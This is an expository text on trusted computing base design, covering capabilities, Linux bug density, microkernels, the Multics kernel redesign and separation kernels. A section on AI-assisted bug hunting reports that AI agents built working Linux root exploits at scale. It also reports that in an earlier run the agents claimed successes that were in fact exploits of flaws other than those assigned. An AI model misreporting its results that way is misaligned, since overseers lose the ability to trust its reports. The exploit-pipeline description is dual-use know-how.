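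Researchers proposed capabilities in the mid-1960s. A capability identifies an object, such as a file or another program, and specifies what its holder may do with it. Each running program has a list of capabilities and can use only the objects on that list. It cannot forge capabilities, and it can alter them only through the supervisor. Two lists can overlap as much or as little as the system's designers want, so privileges do not have to follow a single order.

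With capabilities, the payroll program would have access to the staff records and permission to enter the tax program at a fixed point. When it makes the call, the supervisor switches to the tax program's list of capabilities and adds one that the payroll program passes, for a segment containing only the necessary salaries. The tax program cannot reach the other staff records, and the payroll program cannot read the tax program's code. Both still have to rely on the supervisor, which keeps the lists.

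Hardy argued that capabilities would also have prevented the loss of the billing records. The compiler would have its own capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply another for the debugging output file. A user with no right to change the billing records could not supply a capability for them. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, show a similar solution in Unix. A separate program with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a number that refers to the open file. The compiler never has to look up a file name the user chose.

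Hardy also reported that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced several other mechanisms. He gave no measurements, and he worked for Key Logic, the company behind the capability system KeyKOS. He warned that some designers had added capabilities to traditional mechanisms and ended up with the disadvantages of both.

Lampson's protection matrix is the kind of table Anderson used to picture permissions. A capability list corresponds roughly to a program's row in the matrix, and an access list to an object's column. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), proved that the two approaches are fundamentally different, although the matrix can make them look equivalent. Hardy's compiler illustrates one difference. A capability both identifies a file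 and gives permission to use it, whereas a system with access lists receives a name and then has to decide whose permission to check.

A program that has capabilities for several people's files can still become a confused deputy if it uses the wrong one. Suppose a backup service has a capability for each customer's files and selects one by the customer number in the request. If the service does not check that the number belongs to the requester, any customer can get another's files by entering that customer's number.

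## Why a smaller trusted computing base limits the harm from bugs

The usual advice to keep the TCB small rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The more code a program has, the more bugs it is likely to have.
2. A bug inside the TCB can break the whole security policy, while a bug outside it can misuse only the access that its own component was given.
3. Designers can move much of the code in a typical TCB outside it.
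4. People can examine a small TCB far more thoroughly than a large one.

If all four premises are true, shrinking the TCB leaves fewer bugs where they do the most damage and makes it realistic to look for the rest. Premises 3 and 4 depend on what a system has to do and how its examiners work. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about bugs, and there is a good deal of evidence on both, mostly from Linux.

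Linux has a monolithic kernel, one that includes file systems, drivers and network code. A microkernel contains only basic mechanisms, such as switching between programs and passing messages, and the other services run as separate unprivileged programs.

### Do bugs increase with code?

Software engineers usually measure a program's size in source lines of code (SLOC) and its quality in bugs per thousand SLOC (kSLOC). *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018), a study of critical flaws in Linux, cites two estimates of bug density, which can count only bugs that have been found. Hatton (1997) estimated 6 bugs per kSLOC on average and 0.5 to 1 in the best software, while Mohagheghi and colleagues (2004) estimated 1 to 3.

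The number of bugs may not be proportional to size. Hatton (1997), in *Reexamining the Fault Density–Component Size Connection*, found that medium-sized components had proportionately fewer faults than small or large ones. According to Pipitone (2009), in *Paper*, Hatton concluded from several earlier studies that the number of faults grows with the logarithm of size. Taken literally, this would make dividing programs into small pieces a mistake. If a component of n lines had log₁₀ n faults, one component of 1,000 lines would have 3 faults, but ten components of 100 lines would have 20 in total.

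Small components may only appear to have more faults per line because of how fault density is calculated. A component with one fault has a density of 100 faults per 1,000 lines of code if it is 10 lines long, but 1 per 1,000 if it is 1,000 lines long, so small components can look worse even when faults have nothing to do with size. The Shape of Code's *Optimal function length* (2023) reports that a mathematical artifact produced the U-shaped graphs that people cite as evidence for an ideal length. Either way, the argument for a small TCB requires only that fewer bugs remain inside it, even if the total number of bugs does not fall.

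In *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001), Chou, Yang and colleagues ran 12 automatic checkers over 21 versions of the Linux kernel spanning seven years. Each checker looked for violations of one rule, such as a ban on using memory after releasing it. They found about 1,000 bugs in all, and the number generally rose as the code they checked grew from 105,000 lines to 1.6 million.

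Chou and colleagues also divided the number of violations of each rule by the number of places where a programmer could have broken it. On some rules, the resulting error rate was three to seven times higher in drivers than in the rest of the kernel. They suggested two reasons. Driver developers often know the device better than they know the operating system, and drivers get less testing because few sites have any particular device. For most rules, the longest quarter of functions also had a higher error rate than the shortest quarter, by a factor of up to six.

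*Faults in Linux* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) examined the subject again ten years after the 2001 study. A longer study by the same group, *Faults in Linux 2.6* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2014), covers every version of Linux 2.6, released between 2003 and 2011. The kernel more than doubled in size in that time, but the number of faults per line fell. Developers were introducing faults faster than before, but removing them at a slightly higher rate. Drivers now had a lower fault rate than file systems or processor-specific code, perhaps because the 2001 study had drawn attention to them.

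A kernel can therefore grow for years without becoming less reliable, if developers put enough work into it. Premise 1 still holds with this qualification, because every major part of Linux contained faults. At any given moment, a kernel with fewer parts would have had fewer faults.

Both studies cover only mistakes that an automatic checker can recognize. Most of these are not known to be vulnerabilities, but some are. Palix and colleagues mention a fault in which the kernel used a pointer before testing whether it was empty. An attacker could exploit it to become root, the Unix administrator account, which has complete control of the machine.

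### Thirteen thousand bugs against five

Biggs and colleagues applied the lowest estimate, 0.5 bugs per kSLOC, to the 26 million lines that Linux had in 2018, which gives about 13,000 bugs. They considered this optimistic because kernel code is unusually complex. At the same density, a microkernel of 10 kSLOC would have 5 bugs.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that attackers could exploit 5% of these bugs. Linux would then have 650 exploitable bugs, and the microkernel would have 0.25 on average. If exploitable bugs occur independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of having none is e^(−λ), where λ is the average number, so the chance that the microkernel has at least one is

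1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.22

or 22%. Linux would be practically certain to have one.

The 22% depends heavily on the density of bugs:

| Bugs per kSLOC | Exploitable bugs in 26 million lines | Average exploitable bugs in 10 kSLOC | Chance of at least one in 10 kSLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 650 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 | 1,300 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 3 | 3,900 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 6 | 7,800 | 3 | 95% |

At Hatton's average density, the microkernel almost certainly has an exploitable bug, and an attacker needs only one. That bug is no harder to find than one in Linux, because both kernels have about one for every 3,300 lines. But the microkernel's owner has a realistic prospect of finding and fixing all three of its bugs, which is hopeless with Linux's 7,800. So unless the density is already very low, a small TCB is much safer only if somebody takes advantage of its size to examine it, as premise 4 supposes.

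The Poisson assumption is also too simple, because bugs cluster. Chou and colleagues found that all the errors of one type were in less than 10% of the files they checked. If exploitable bugs always came in pairs, an average of 0.25 bugs would mean an average of 0.125 pairs, and the chance of at least one would fall to 12%. More microkernels would have no exploitable bugs, but the rest would have at least two each.

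### Linux today and the falling cost of finding flaws

Linux has kept growing. Open Source For You's *Linux Kernel Heads Past 40.98M Lines With 7.3-rc1* reports that a recent test version has 30.9 million lines of code, plus about 10 million comment and blank lines. On the same assumptions as before, that code would contain about 15,500 bugs, about 770 of them exploitable.

In October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased AI model to search for such flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the stages. AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the actions, first selected the security-relevant parts of the kernel that a user with few privileges can reach, about 7% of the code. Other agents searched that part and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. The next group triggered 1,724 of them on isolated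 virtual machines. Finally, agents wrote programs that exploited the most promising bugs to make an ordinary user root on machines with the standard protections switched on. OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws that could be exploited this way. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw.

The 948 flaws outnumber the 770 estimated for the whole kernel, although they came from only 7% of it. That part has 2.2 to 2.9 million lines, depending on whether one counts comments and blanks, so the agents found 0.3 to 0.4 exploitable flaws per kSLOC, compared with the 0.025 assumed in the illustration. OpenAI chose the most exposed code, so the higher rate probably doesn't apply to the rest of Linux. However, much of a microkernel is exposed too, because it handles requests from unprivileged programs. If its code had the same flaw rate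 as the part of Linux that OpenAI searched, 10 kSLOC would contain three or four exploitable flaws.

These are OpenAI's own figures. In an earlier run, its agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that in 20 of them the agents had exploited a different flaw from the one assigned. The company then added an independent check, and its researchers review every exploit before anything goes to the Linux maintainers. By the end of the ten-day project, maintainers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws.

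Other AI-assisted searches have found individual flaws. Whittaker (2026), in *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*, describes GhostLock, which the security company Nebula found with its own AI tool. It lets an ordinary user become root in about five seconds and reportedly works 97% of the time. GhostLock is a use-after-free, meaning that the kernel keeps using memory after releasing it, when an attacker may have put something else there. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*, reports another use-after-free in the code that schedules network traffic.

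Chou and colleagues already had a checker for use-after-free errors in 2001. The bugs they tracked lasted 1.8 years on average, and those in Palix and colleagues' longer study lasted 2.5 to 3 years. GhostLock lasted about 15 years, in code that programs throughout Linux use to coordinate with one another. The age and heavy use of kernel code are therefore weak evidence that it has no exploitable bugs.

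The number of bugs in a TCB matters more as bugs get cheaper to find. When an expert needed a long investigation to find each exploitable flaw, attackers could use only a few of the flaws in a large kernel, and most of the rest did no harm because nobody knew about them. When finding a flaw costs $1,280, an attacker can afford to look for the rest.

Defenders can run the same searches. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who wrote in November 2026 that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true". If defenders could find and fix every flaw in a large kernel, its size would matter much less.

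However, a large kernel keeps gaining new bugs. Linux 7.3-rc1 is about 560,000 lines longer than Linux 7.2. Even if only half of those lines are code, the optimistic assumptions give 140 new bugs in one release, 7 of them exploitable. Biggs and colleagues report that the L4 family of microkernels grew only from about 6,000 to 9,000 lines of code in 20 years.

A small kernel is also cheap to search for bugs. OpenAI spent about $1.2 million searching 2.2 to 2.9 million lines, so searching 10,000 lines at the same rate would cost around $5,000. The owner could afford to repeat the search after every change. An attacker could also afford to search the kernel, but would find only the bugs that the owner's searches had missed.

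### What a bug outside the TCB can do

In practice, Premise 2 holds only if a particular design actually limits what components outside the TCB can access, although it seems true by definition because the TCB contains everything that can break the policy. Biggs and colleagues describe one driver whose access would be limited in this way and another whose access would not.

The OZWPAN driver communicates with wireless devices over Wi-Fi. A subtraction in the driver could produce a negative number, which it treated as a very large length. An attacker could send a packet that made the driver copy far too much data into a small area of memory. In Linux the driver runs inside the kernel, so the attacker might crash the machine or run code with the kernel's privileges. On a microkernel the driver would be a separate program, and the same bug could overwrite only that program's memory. The attacker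 would gain the driver's permissions, which in a well-designed system would allow little more than exchanging messages with the Wi-Fi program and with applications that use the wireless device.

The second case is a phone's touchscreen driver. It needs access to the I2C bus, an internal connection shared with other parts of the phone. An attacker who controlled the driver could use that bus to replace the phone's firmware or its boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. Neither had a digital signature that would have exposed a forgery. Both run before the kernel, so the attacker would control the phone even if the kernel had no bugs.

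Moving the touchscreen driver out of the kernel would not remove it from the TCB, because a malicious version could still break the policy using only the access the driver needs to work. To remove it, the phone's designers would have to make the hardware reject unsigned firmware, or put something between the driver and the bus to block commands that would break the policy.

A component can also do great harm with access it is meant to have, as the web server program in the doctor's practice could. Keeping that program out of the kernel protects the rest of the machine but not the patients' results.

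When designers move code out of the kernel, they move its bugs out too. Suppose they divide the 26 million lines of Linux into 100 unprivileged programs of equal size, each with access to 1% of the data, and run them on a microkernel of 10 kSLOC. If there are 650 exploitable bugs, each program has 6.5 on average, and the chance that a particular program has none is e^(−6.5), or about 0.15%. An attacker can therefore still expect to succeed against any program he can reach, but one successful attack now exposes 1% of the data instead of all of it.

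Real systems divide less evenly than this. A program that manages the file system can usually read most of the files, so a bug in it does far more harm than a bug in a sound-card driver. The benefit of dividing a system depends much more on how finely designers can divide access than on how many programs they create.

### When an attacker combines two bugs

An attacker who has taken over one program can use it to attack others. In the example with 100 programs, taking over a second one gives him 2% of the data. To do this, he needs a bug in the second program that he can trigger with messages from the first. If one in ten of the second program's exploitable bugs can be triggered this way, it has an average of 0.65 such bugs, and the chance of at least one is 48%. If the first program can send messages to 20 others, the attacker can expect to take over nine or ten of them. Designers can reduce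 this number by letting each program communicate only with those it needs.

Attacking the kernel is more rewarding because a bug there can give an attacker access to everything. Every program can make requests to the kernel, so an attacker who controls any program can try to exploit such a bug. With a monolithic kernel, one exploitable bug in a driver is enough. With a microkernel, the attacker also needs a suitable bug in the microkernel itself. The chance that one exists is 22% on the most optimistic estimate and 95% at Hatton's average bug density, in which case dividing the rest of the system only delays a capable attacker.

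Two programs can also do more harm together than the sum of what each could do alone. Suppose the doctor's practice adds a program that compiles statistics from the test results but has no network access. Another program downloads software updates but cannot read the results. An attacker who takes over only the updating program learns nothing about the patients. If he also takes over the statistics program, and both can use the same folder, he can have the statistics program copy every result into the folder and the updating program send the copies out. Testing the programs one at a time would miss this, but the second round of the membership test, in which both misbehave at once, would reveal it. The simplest remedy is to remove the shared folder.

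Calculations like these assume that different programs have different bugs, but programs often share them. Chou and colleagues found that errors clustered most where programmers did not know a rule and copied code that broke it. If all 100 programs use the same faulty library to read their messages, a single exploit may work against all of them. Dividing the system into programs offers little protection against that bug, so the library deserves almost as much examination as the kernel.

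### Is size the right measure?

One objection to counting lines is that a short program can be harder to get right than a long one. In Multics, for example, ring 0 had 157,000 words, far fewer than Victor Voydock, who took the 1973 census that Clark reprinted, had expected. The central parts of the compiler for PL/I, ring 0's main language, had 118,000. Yet people found ring 0 extremely hard to understand.

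Voydock looked for the reason in the number of entry points, the places where one procedure can call another. Ring 0 had 1,201 entry points, or one for every 131 words, while the compiler had 325, or one for every 363 words. When procedures call one another in so many places, a programmer who changes one has more of the others to check.

Entry points are an imperfect measure too. Voydock warned that a large number of entry points can be a symptom of complexity, so removing some would not necessarily simplify the system. The number also depends on how the code is packaged. Multics programmers had bound the 305 separately compiled pieces of ring 0 into 50 larger ones, which left 909 entry points accessible from outside the larger pieces. Most of the entry points concerned only calls within ring 0. Forsdick and Reed's search for ways to attack ring 0 from other rings covered only about 170.

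Voydock's comparison is a good reason not to choose between two kernels because one is a third longer, but it is a much weaker objection to comparing 10,000 source lines of code with 26 million lines. Chou and colleagues ran four of their checkers on both OpenBSD and Linux and found that OpenBSD's error rates were 1.2 to 6 times those of Linux. Even if every line of a microkernel were ten times as likely to contain a bug as a line of Linux, a 10,000-line microkernel would have 1/260 as many bugs.

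Another objection is that the usual figures for Linux count code that many machines never run. Leemhuis, in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, reports that drivers make up more than half of Linux, and a machine typically loads only the drivers for its own hardware. The total also depends on the counting program. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk ran several on the same copy of Linux. Their counts ranged from 30.5 to 32.5 million lines of code, mainly because one program ignored a type of file that describes hardware. The driver for AMD's graphics processors alone has about 6.35 million lines, many of which are automatically generated definitions.

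A fairer figure might be the 7% of Linux that OpenAI's agents selected as both reachable and important for security. That is still more than 200 times the size of a 10 kSLOC microkernel. It probably underestimates the TCB, because a malicious device or a compromised administrator's program may be able to reach code that an ordinary user cannot.

Counts for small kernels tend to be too low instead, because they leave out code that the kernel's developers did not write. *safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2027) examines this problem in kernels written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects code that could misuse memory. Some of these kernels use the compiler, instead of the processor's memory protection, to keep components apart. All the components can then run in the same memory and in privileged mode, which makes calls between them much faster. The compiler cannot check certain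 operations, such as direct access to a device, so programmers have to mark the code that performs them as "unsafe". A mistake in that code can let one component interfere with any other, so all the unsafe code is part of the TCB.

Xu and colleagues measured several of these kernels by linked code size, which counts every line that goes into the finished kernel, including lines from libraries. They listed the lines from core and alloc, two of Rust's standard libraries, separately:

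| Kernel | Lines from core and alloc | Other linked lines | Share from core and alloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tock | 1,911 | 2,903 | 40% |
| RedLeaf | 4,357 | 17,240 | 20% |
| Theseus | 8,720 | 40,459 | 18% |
| Asterinas | 9,442 | 11,090 | 46% |

Counting only the other lines would miss almost half of Asterinas. The third column also includes other libraries that contain unsafe code, so each kernel's developers wrote even fewer lines than it shows. Tock is the smallest partly because it is designed for simple low-power devices and so does less.

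Linked code size still leaves out the Rust compiler, because the compiler is not part of the finished kernel. If the compiler wrongly accepts a program that misuses memory, one component may be able to read another's data, so the compiler belongs to the TCB of any system that relies on it to keep components apart. Xu and colleagues include it in the TCB of their own microkernel, safeL4, along with the linker that assembles the finished program, the firmware and the processor. They also include every device that can write directly to memory, and its driver, because their prototype cannot yet restrict which addresses these devices can reach. A fair comparison with a microkernel that relies on the processor's memory protection would have to count all of these for safeL4, and whatever the other microkernel relies on instead.

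## What can be moved out of a kernel and what stays trusted

From 1974 to 1977, the Multics Kernel Design Project tested premise 3, that designers can move much of a typical TCB's code out of it. The US Air Force, one of the sponsors, wanted to use Multics for sensitive information, which required auditing every program that could break the system's security. *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark and colleagues, 1977) puts these programs at 54,000 lines of source code, which a hundred or more programmers had worked on.

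The group used "kernel" for every program, in any ring, that carried out or affected access control, so their kernel was close to the software part of the TCB. About 10,000 of its lines were in the Answering Service, which ran outside ring 0, checked passwords at login, and kept the accounts.

### What Multics could do without

The researchers tried removing functions that did not need the kernel's protection, splitting others into separate processes with their own memory, and reorganizing what was left so that an auditor could follow it.

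The dynamic linker was easy to remove. It connects a running program to the procedures it calls, so it works only on behalf of one user. Removing it cut 2,000 lines, about 4% of the kernel, and 11% of the entry points through which users could call the kernel. Part of the code that managed names shrank to a quarter of its size when it was moved out, because most of its complexity had come from being in the kernel. Of the Answering Service's 10,000 lines, fewer than 1,000 had to stay. These created each user's process and gave it its access rights, while the rest only exchanged text with people logging in.

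Sometimes a function could be moved out of the kernel only if there was another way to keep information secret. In Multics, a file's own access list determined who could use it, so a user might be allowed to read a budget stored in a directory he was not allowed to look into. The old supervisor followed the whole path to the file and returned either "file found" or "no access". A user who got "no access" could not tell whether the directories on the path existed. In the new design, the user's own program followed the path and the kernel searched one directory at a time, so each result could reveal that a directory existed.

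Richard Bratt solved this by making the kernel return an identifier for any name in a directory the user could not see, even if the name did not exist. The kernel accepted these invented identifiers in later searches. The user learned only at the end that he had no access, and could not tell whether the path was real. Schroeder and colleagues considered the trick elegant but unsatisfying.

### The loop between paging and process control

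Other parts had to stay in the kernel but were hard to audit because they depended on one another. In Multics, an auditor could not show that page control worked without assuming that process control did, and vice versa. Page control fetched pages of data from disk into main memory when programs needed them. While it fetched a page, it relied on process control to give the processor to another process. Process control stored the states of inactive processes in segments that might be on disk, so it relied on page control to fetch them.

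The researchers broke this loop by dividing process control into two layers. The lower layer provides a fixed number of virtual processors and always keeps their states in main memory, so it never needs page control. The upper layer provides as many user processes as needed and stores their states in segments. It shares some of the virtual processors among these processes, and the others permanently run parts of the kernel, including page control. An auditor can then check the lower layer, page control and the upper layer in that order.

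The lower layer sometimes has to notify a user process whose state is on disk. David Reed solved this problem with a message queue in main memory between the layers. The lower layer leaves a message there and does not wait for the upper layer to act on it.

Most of the other loops came from limits and exceptional conditions. For example, a directory could have a quota of disk pages. When a file grew, page control had to read a table belonging to a higher-level part of the kernel to find the quota that applied. In the new design, the hardware reports growth separately from an ordinary missing page, and the report goes directly to the higher level.

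This reorganization removed few lines of code, because the operations were still necessary. It did remove connections between them, an improvement that a line count doesn't measure. The group predicted that the two layers of the new process control would together be about as fast as the old system, but it finished and studied only the lower layer.

### From 101,623 lines to about 38,000

In the report's third part, Douglas Wells estimated how much the kernel would shrink if Multics adopted all the ideas. He started from the version running in June 1977, when ring 0 was 48% larger than at the start of the project. He also counted programs that the figure of 54,000 had left out, such as those for backup.

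| Version of the kernel | Lines | Share of the 1977 kernel | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multics in June 1977 | 101,623 | 100% | None |
| After changes that the group had tried or could estimate well | 61,075 | 60% | Almost none |
| After further changes, many without a completed trial | 44,439 | 44% | Loss of directories that a user can add to but not read |
| After moving ordinary access lists out | About 38,000 | 37% | The kernel no longer guarantees the access lists |

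Not all of this reduction is evidence for premise 3. About 14,000 of the 40,500 lines saved in the first step were obsolete code and programming-language support, much of which the kernel never used. Another saving of 3,000 lines came from moving control of printers, tapes and terminals to a separate processor, which would need its own kernel of 1,000 to 2,000 lines. A different estimate goes from the original 54,000 lines to 26,000, and 8,000 of the 28,000 lines saved come from rewriting assembly language in PL/I. That shortens the source, but the group's experiments suggested that it more than doubles the number of machine instructions.

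Whether access lists can be moved out of the kernel depends on which policy the kernel has to enforce. Multics had military classifications, with separate categories for different subjects, and access lists that let users share their own files. If the access lists left the kernel, a bug in them could not release secret data to someone without clearance, but it could let one user read another's files if both worked in the same category. Multics had fewer than 72 categories, so on a machine with more than 72 users, at least two had to share one. The access-list code would therefore still be part of the TCB for the users' policy, though not for the military policy.

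Nobody built the smaller kernel. The Air Force suspended the project in October 1976, after most of the experiments but before verification or the planned rewrite of the supervisor. Wells calculated that eight people could write 38,000 lines in about two years. Schroeder and colleagues regarded 38,000 lines as an upper limit, since a fresh design should be simpler, and noted that projects to build a security kernel for Unix, which did less, were aiming for about 4,000.

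### Trusted processes

Code moved out of the kernel can still be part of the TCB. Rushby used the example of a print spooler, which stores documents until the printer is free. Suppose the kernel enforces the Bell and LaPadula rules, which forbid a program to read files classified above its own level or write to files below it. If the spooler and its files all have the highest classification, users with lower clearances cannot check whether their own documents have reached the printer. Designers therefore usually give each file its owner's classification and run the spooler at the highest level, where it can read them all.

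After printing an unclassified document, the spooler has to delete the file. Deletion is a kind of writing, so the kernel forbids it. The ban has some justification, because a malicious spooler could read a secret document and signal its contents by deleting some unclassified files and keeping others. With eight files waiting, it could send eight bits, enough for one letter, to any user who could see which files had gone. The designers must either let printed files pile up or exempt the spooler from the rule, which makes it a trusted process.

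The exempted spooler does not run in privileged mode, so a bug in it cannot directly overwrite the kernel's memory. But it can read documents at every level and pass their contents to people without clearance, so it has to be examined as carefully as the kernel. Rushby found the same problem in KSOS, a system built around a security kernel. Its trusted processes included printer spoolers, the programs for saving and restoring files, and part of the network software.

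The ACCAT Guard, described earlier, was an extreme case. Its designers built it on the KSOS kernel, which let information flow only from lower to higher classifications. Half of the Guard's work was to send messages the other way after an officer had approved them, so it needed trusted processes that could bypass the kernel's main rule. Rushby quoted a report that verifying these processes had taken "far more resources than originally planned", and he doubted that the kernel had made the Guard any more secure.

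Rushby thought it was a mistake to make the kernel impose one policy on every component. A print spooler, for example, needs rules of its own. It must print the right classification on each cover page and must not mix pages from different jobs. Knowing that the kernel enforces the general policy does little to show that the spooler follows these rules.

### The separation kernel

He suggested that designers begin by imagining a system in which every component has its own computer, with cables only to the others it needs. Each user has a separate machine connected to a shared file server. The file server runs a single program, and only that program has to enforce the rules on reading and writing. To add a print server, the designers run cables to it from the users' machines and the file server. The file server can let the print server delete print files, which ordinary users cannot do through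 this service. The print server is still in the TCB, but its special permission is now limited to one operation that people can examine.

Rushby's main example was a device that sits between a computer and a network and encrypts the contents of every packet the computer sends. The "red" component receives the packets and passes their contents to an encryption unit. The "black" component receives the encrypted contents and sends them over the network. Black also needs the packet headers, which contain information such as the destination, so a second channel carries them unencrypted from red to black.

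Users' data must never reach the network unencrypted. Red handles unencrypted data and contains too much software to verify, so a malicious version could send the data through the header channel. Rushby therefore put a small program, the censor, into that channel to check that everything passing through has the form of a legitimate header. The censor is the only software in the device with a security-critical task, but security also depends on the encryption unit and on there being no other path from red to black.

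The censor limits leaks but does not eliminate them. Suppose each header has a priority field with 16 permitted values, and the device sends 100 packets a second. Red could then leak 400 bits a second by hiding four bits in each choice of priority, and every header would still look legitimate. The censor could prevent this by setting the priority itself, but Red might still leak data in other ways, such as through the timing of packets. Rushby claimed only that a fairly simple censor could reduce the leak to an acceptable level. Red is therefore outside the TCB only if the policy tolerates the remaining leak.

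A separation kernel lets all these components run on one processor. Each component runs in an environment it cannot distinguish from a machine of its own, and components can communicate only through the channels specified in the design. The kernel contains no rules about classifications or headers, and no component needs an exemption from its restrictions.

The Secure User Environment, the small British kernel described earlier, worked this way. Each component had a fixed area of memory and permanent control of its own devices. The designers excluded direct memory access and used special hardware to make up for the lost speed. Because the kernel did not have to manage transfers to and from devices, it did little more than switch between components, carry their messages and pass on signals from devices. It occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including its data.

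Rushby proposed checking a separation kernel for hidden channels by cutting the permitted ones. Suppose two components, red and black, communicate through a shared area of memory X. The examiner replaces X with X1 wherever red uses it and with X2 wherever black does. If the components are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them.

Isolation has a precise definition. Let R(s) be everything red can observe when the whole machine is in state s, and let B(s) be the same for black. Suppose the machine carries out an operation for red and moves from state s to state t. The kernel must ensure that

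R(t) = f(R(s)) and B(t) = B(s)

where f is the effect the operation would have on a private machine belonging to red. The first equation means that the result for red depends only on what red could already observe. The second means that black observes no change. Rushby added four conditions, which cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation.

### Why file managers often stay trusted

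A separation kernel can be tiny because other programs manage the files, printers and network lines, but some of those programs must also be trusted. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, explained the problem by comparing it to an office where nobody trusts the clerks. A guard lets clerks who handle secret papers fetch unclassified folders from a vault, but makes sure they carry nothing into it.

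Inside the unclassified vault, a filing clerk fetches folders and records where each one belongs. The vault contains 26 folders of different sizes. A dishonest clerk from the secret office asks for the 5th smallest, then the 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st. The filing clerk turns these numbers into letters and writes the result, ENIGMA, in a new unclassified folder. Secret information has now reached the unclassified vault, even though the guard checked every trip correctly.

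The filing clerk corresponds to a program that manages files. Rushby argued that such a manager can be left untrusted only if each classification level has its own copy of the resource and the manager keeps no private record between requests. Many resource managers cannot meet these conditions. For example, if the office has only one telephone line, an operator has to identify each caller and connect the call to the right room, so everyone has to trust the operator.

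Rushby therefore counted the separation mechanism and every component with a trusted function as part of the TCB. He advised designers to keep the trusted part of each manager small and in its own compartment. For example, a simple program could divide a disk into separate "mini-disks", and the more complicated file system could build on these instead of the raw disk.

### Microkernels and the cost of a message

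Microkernels use a similar structure for general-purpose systems. The idea goes back to Per Brinch Hansen's Nucleus, described in 1970. Programs called servers provide services outside the kernel, and an application requests a service by sending a message through the kernel.

These messages add work for the processor. On a monolithic kernel, an application that reads a file enters privileged mode and later returns, which makes two mode switches. Biggs and colleagues explain that the same request takes four mode switches on a microkernel. The application enters the kernel to send its message, the kernel passes control to the file server, the server enters the kernel to reply, and the kernel returns control to the application. The processor also makes two context switches, each changing from one program's memory to another's. If the file server has to message a disk driver, that adds another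 four mode switches and two context switches.

Like the phone's touchscreen driver, a driver that runs as a separate program may still have dangerous access. *Isolating Untrusted Extensions*, Herder's talk about the microkernel system MINIX 3, lists seven powers that the system has to restrict separately, including the use of memory, processor instructions, devices, messages and direct memory access. If the designers forget to restrict direct memory access, a driver may be able to make its device overwrite the kernel. MINIX 3 only provides ways to restrict extensions, and whoever installs an extension has to choose the policy. The program that starts extensions and passes their policies to the other servers therefore stays in the TCB.

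Some of the most basic unprivileged programs also stay in the trusted computing base (TCB). For Genode, a framework for building systems out of small components, Feske, in *reduce genode TCB*, put the unavoidable part at about 20,000 lines of code, including the microkernel and low-level code outside it. Xen, a hypervisor that many cloud services have used to run different customers' systems on one machine, is also fairly small. But a control virtual machine with a large operating system has usually managed the other virtual machines, so it is part of their TCB too. Researchers have shown that designers can split this control machine into smaller parts with narrower jobs.

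### Torvalds against Tanenbaum

In January 1992, Andrew Tanenbaum, who had written the original MINIX for teaching, posted a message titled "LINUX is obsolete" to an internet newsgroup. He argued that a monolithic kernel was a return to the 1970s and that microkernels could now be as fast. Linus Torvalds, who had released Linux a few months earlier, agreed that microkernels were better in theory. But he replied that Linux was available and worked, while the GNU project's microkernel system was still unfinished. He also pointed out that MINIX, despite its microkernel design, had a file system that could not work on several requests at once. Tanenbaum answered that this ability would only improve speed, would be useless on a small computer with one active job, and would make the code more complex.

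The next few years seemed to support Torvalds. Biggs and colleagues cite IBM's attempt to build Workplace OS on the Mach microkernel as a $2 billion failure caused by the performance problems of early microkernels. In 1993, Chen and Bershad claimed that microkernels were inherently slow.

Jochen Liedtke answered that claim with his L4 microkernel, which also appeared in 1993 and made messages about ten times faster. Other researchers later ran Linux as an unprivileged program on L4, and it lost only a few percent of its speed. According to Biggs and colleagues, a message and its reply on L4 typically take 500 to 800 processor cycles. That adds 1% to 1.6% to a service that takes 50,000 cycles, but 50% to 80% to one that takes only 1,000, so designers still have to avoid dividing a system into programs that constantly exchange small requests.

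Torvalds later put more weight on complexity. A file system and memory manager in the same kernel can share a table. As separate programs, they have to exchange messages to keep their information consistent, which is notoriously hard to get right. Rushby had answered a similar objection in 1981 by arguing that the components of a single kernel interact just as much, only less noticeably. The loops in Multics support him, since its structure looked almost linear until the researchers examined it closely. Yet Reed's message queue shows that separating the parts can require new inventions.

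A divided system can have fewer bugs in its TCB even if Torvalds is right that it has more bugs overall. If the file server and memory manager have inconsistent information about a page, a user may lose data, but neither program gains access that it did not already have. The objection that a microkernel cannot support a complete operating system is also harder to maintain now. Biggs and colleagues point to QNX, which is common in safety-critical equipment, and to Google's Fuchsia.

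### Using a service without trusting it

A file server outside the kernel can still read and alter every file it stores. An application can remove the server from its TCB for confidentiality and integrity by cryptographically protecting files before sending them. The Multics group had planned to do this with backups. A small part of the kernel would encrypt each segment, and a larger program outside the kernel would write the encrypted copy to tape. The kernel would be 2,300 lines shorter, even after allowing about 1,000 lines for encryption and for inspecting the tapes.

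Suppose an application stores its records on a file server that an attacker controls. The application encrypts each record and uses its secret key to calculate a tag, a short code that nobody without the key can produce. It calculates the tag from both the record and its name, so the tag won't match if the server changes the record or returns a different one.

The server can also return an old version of the right record with its matching tag, and every check will succeed. To detect this, the application must keep something that the server cannot alter, such as the latest version number of each record. If there are a million records, it could instead combine all their tags into one short value, but it must still keep at least that value and the key in storage it can trust.

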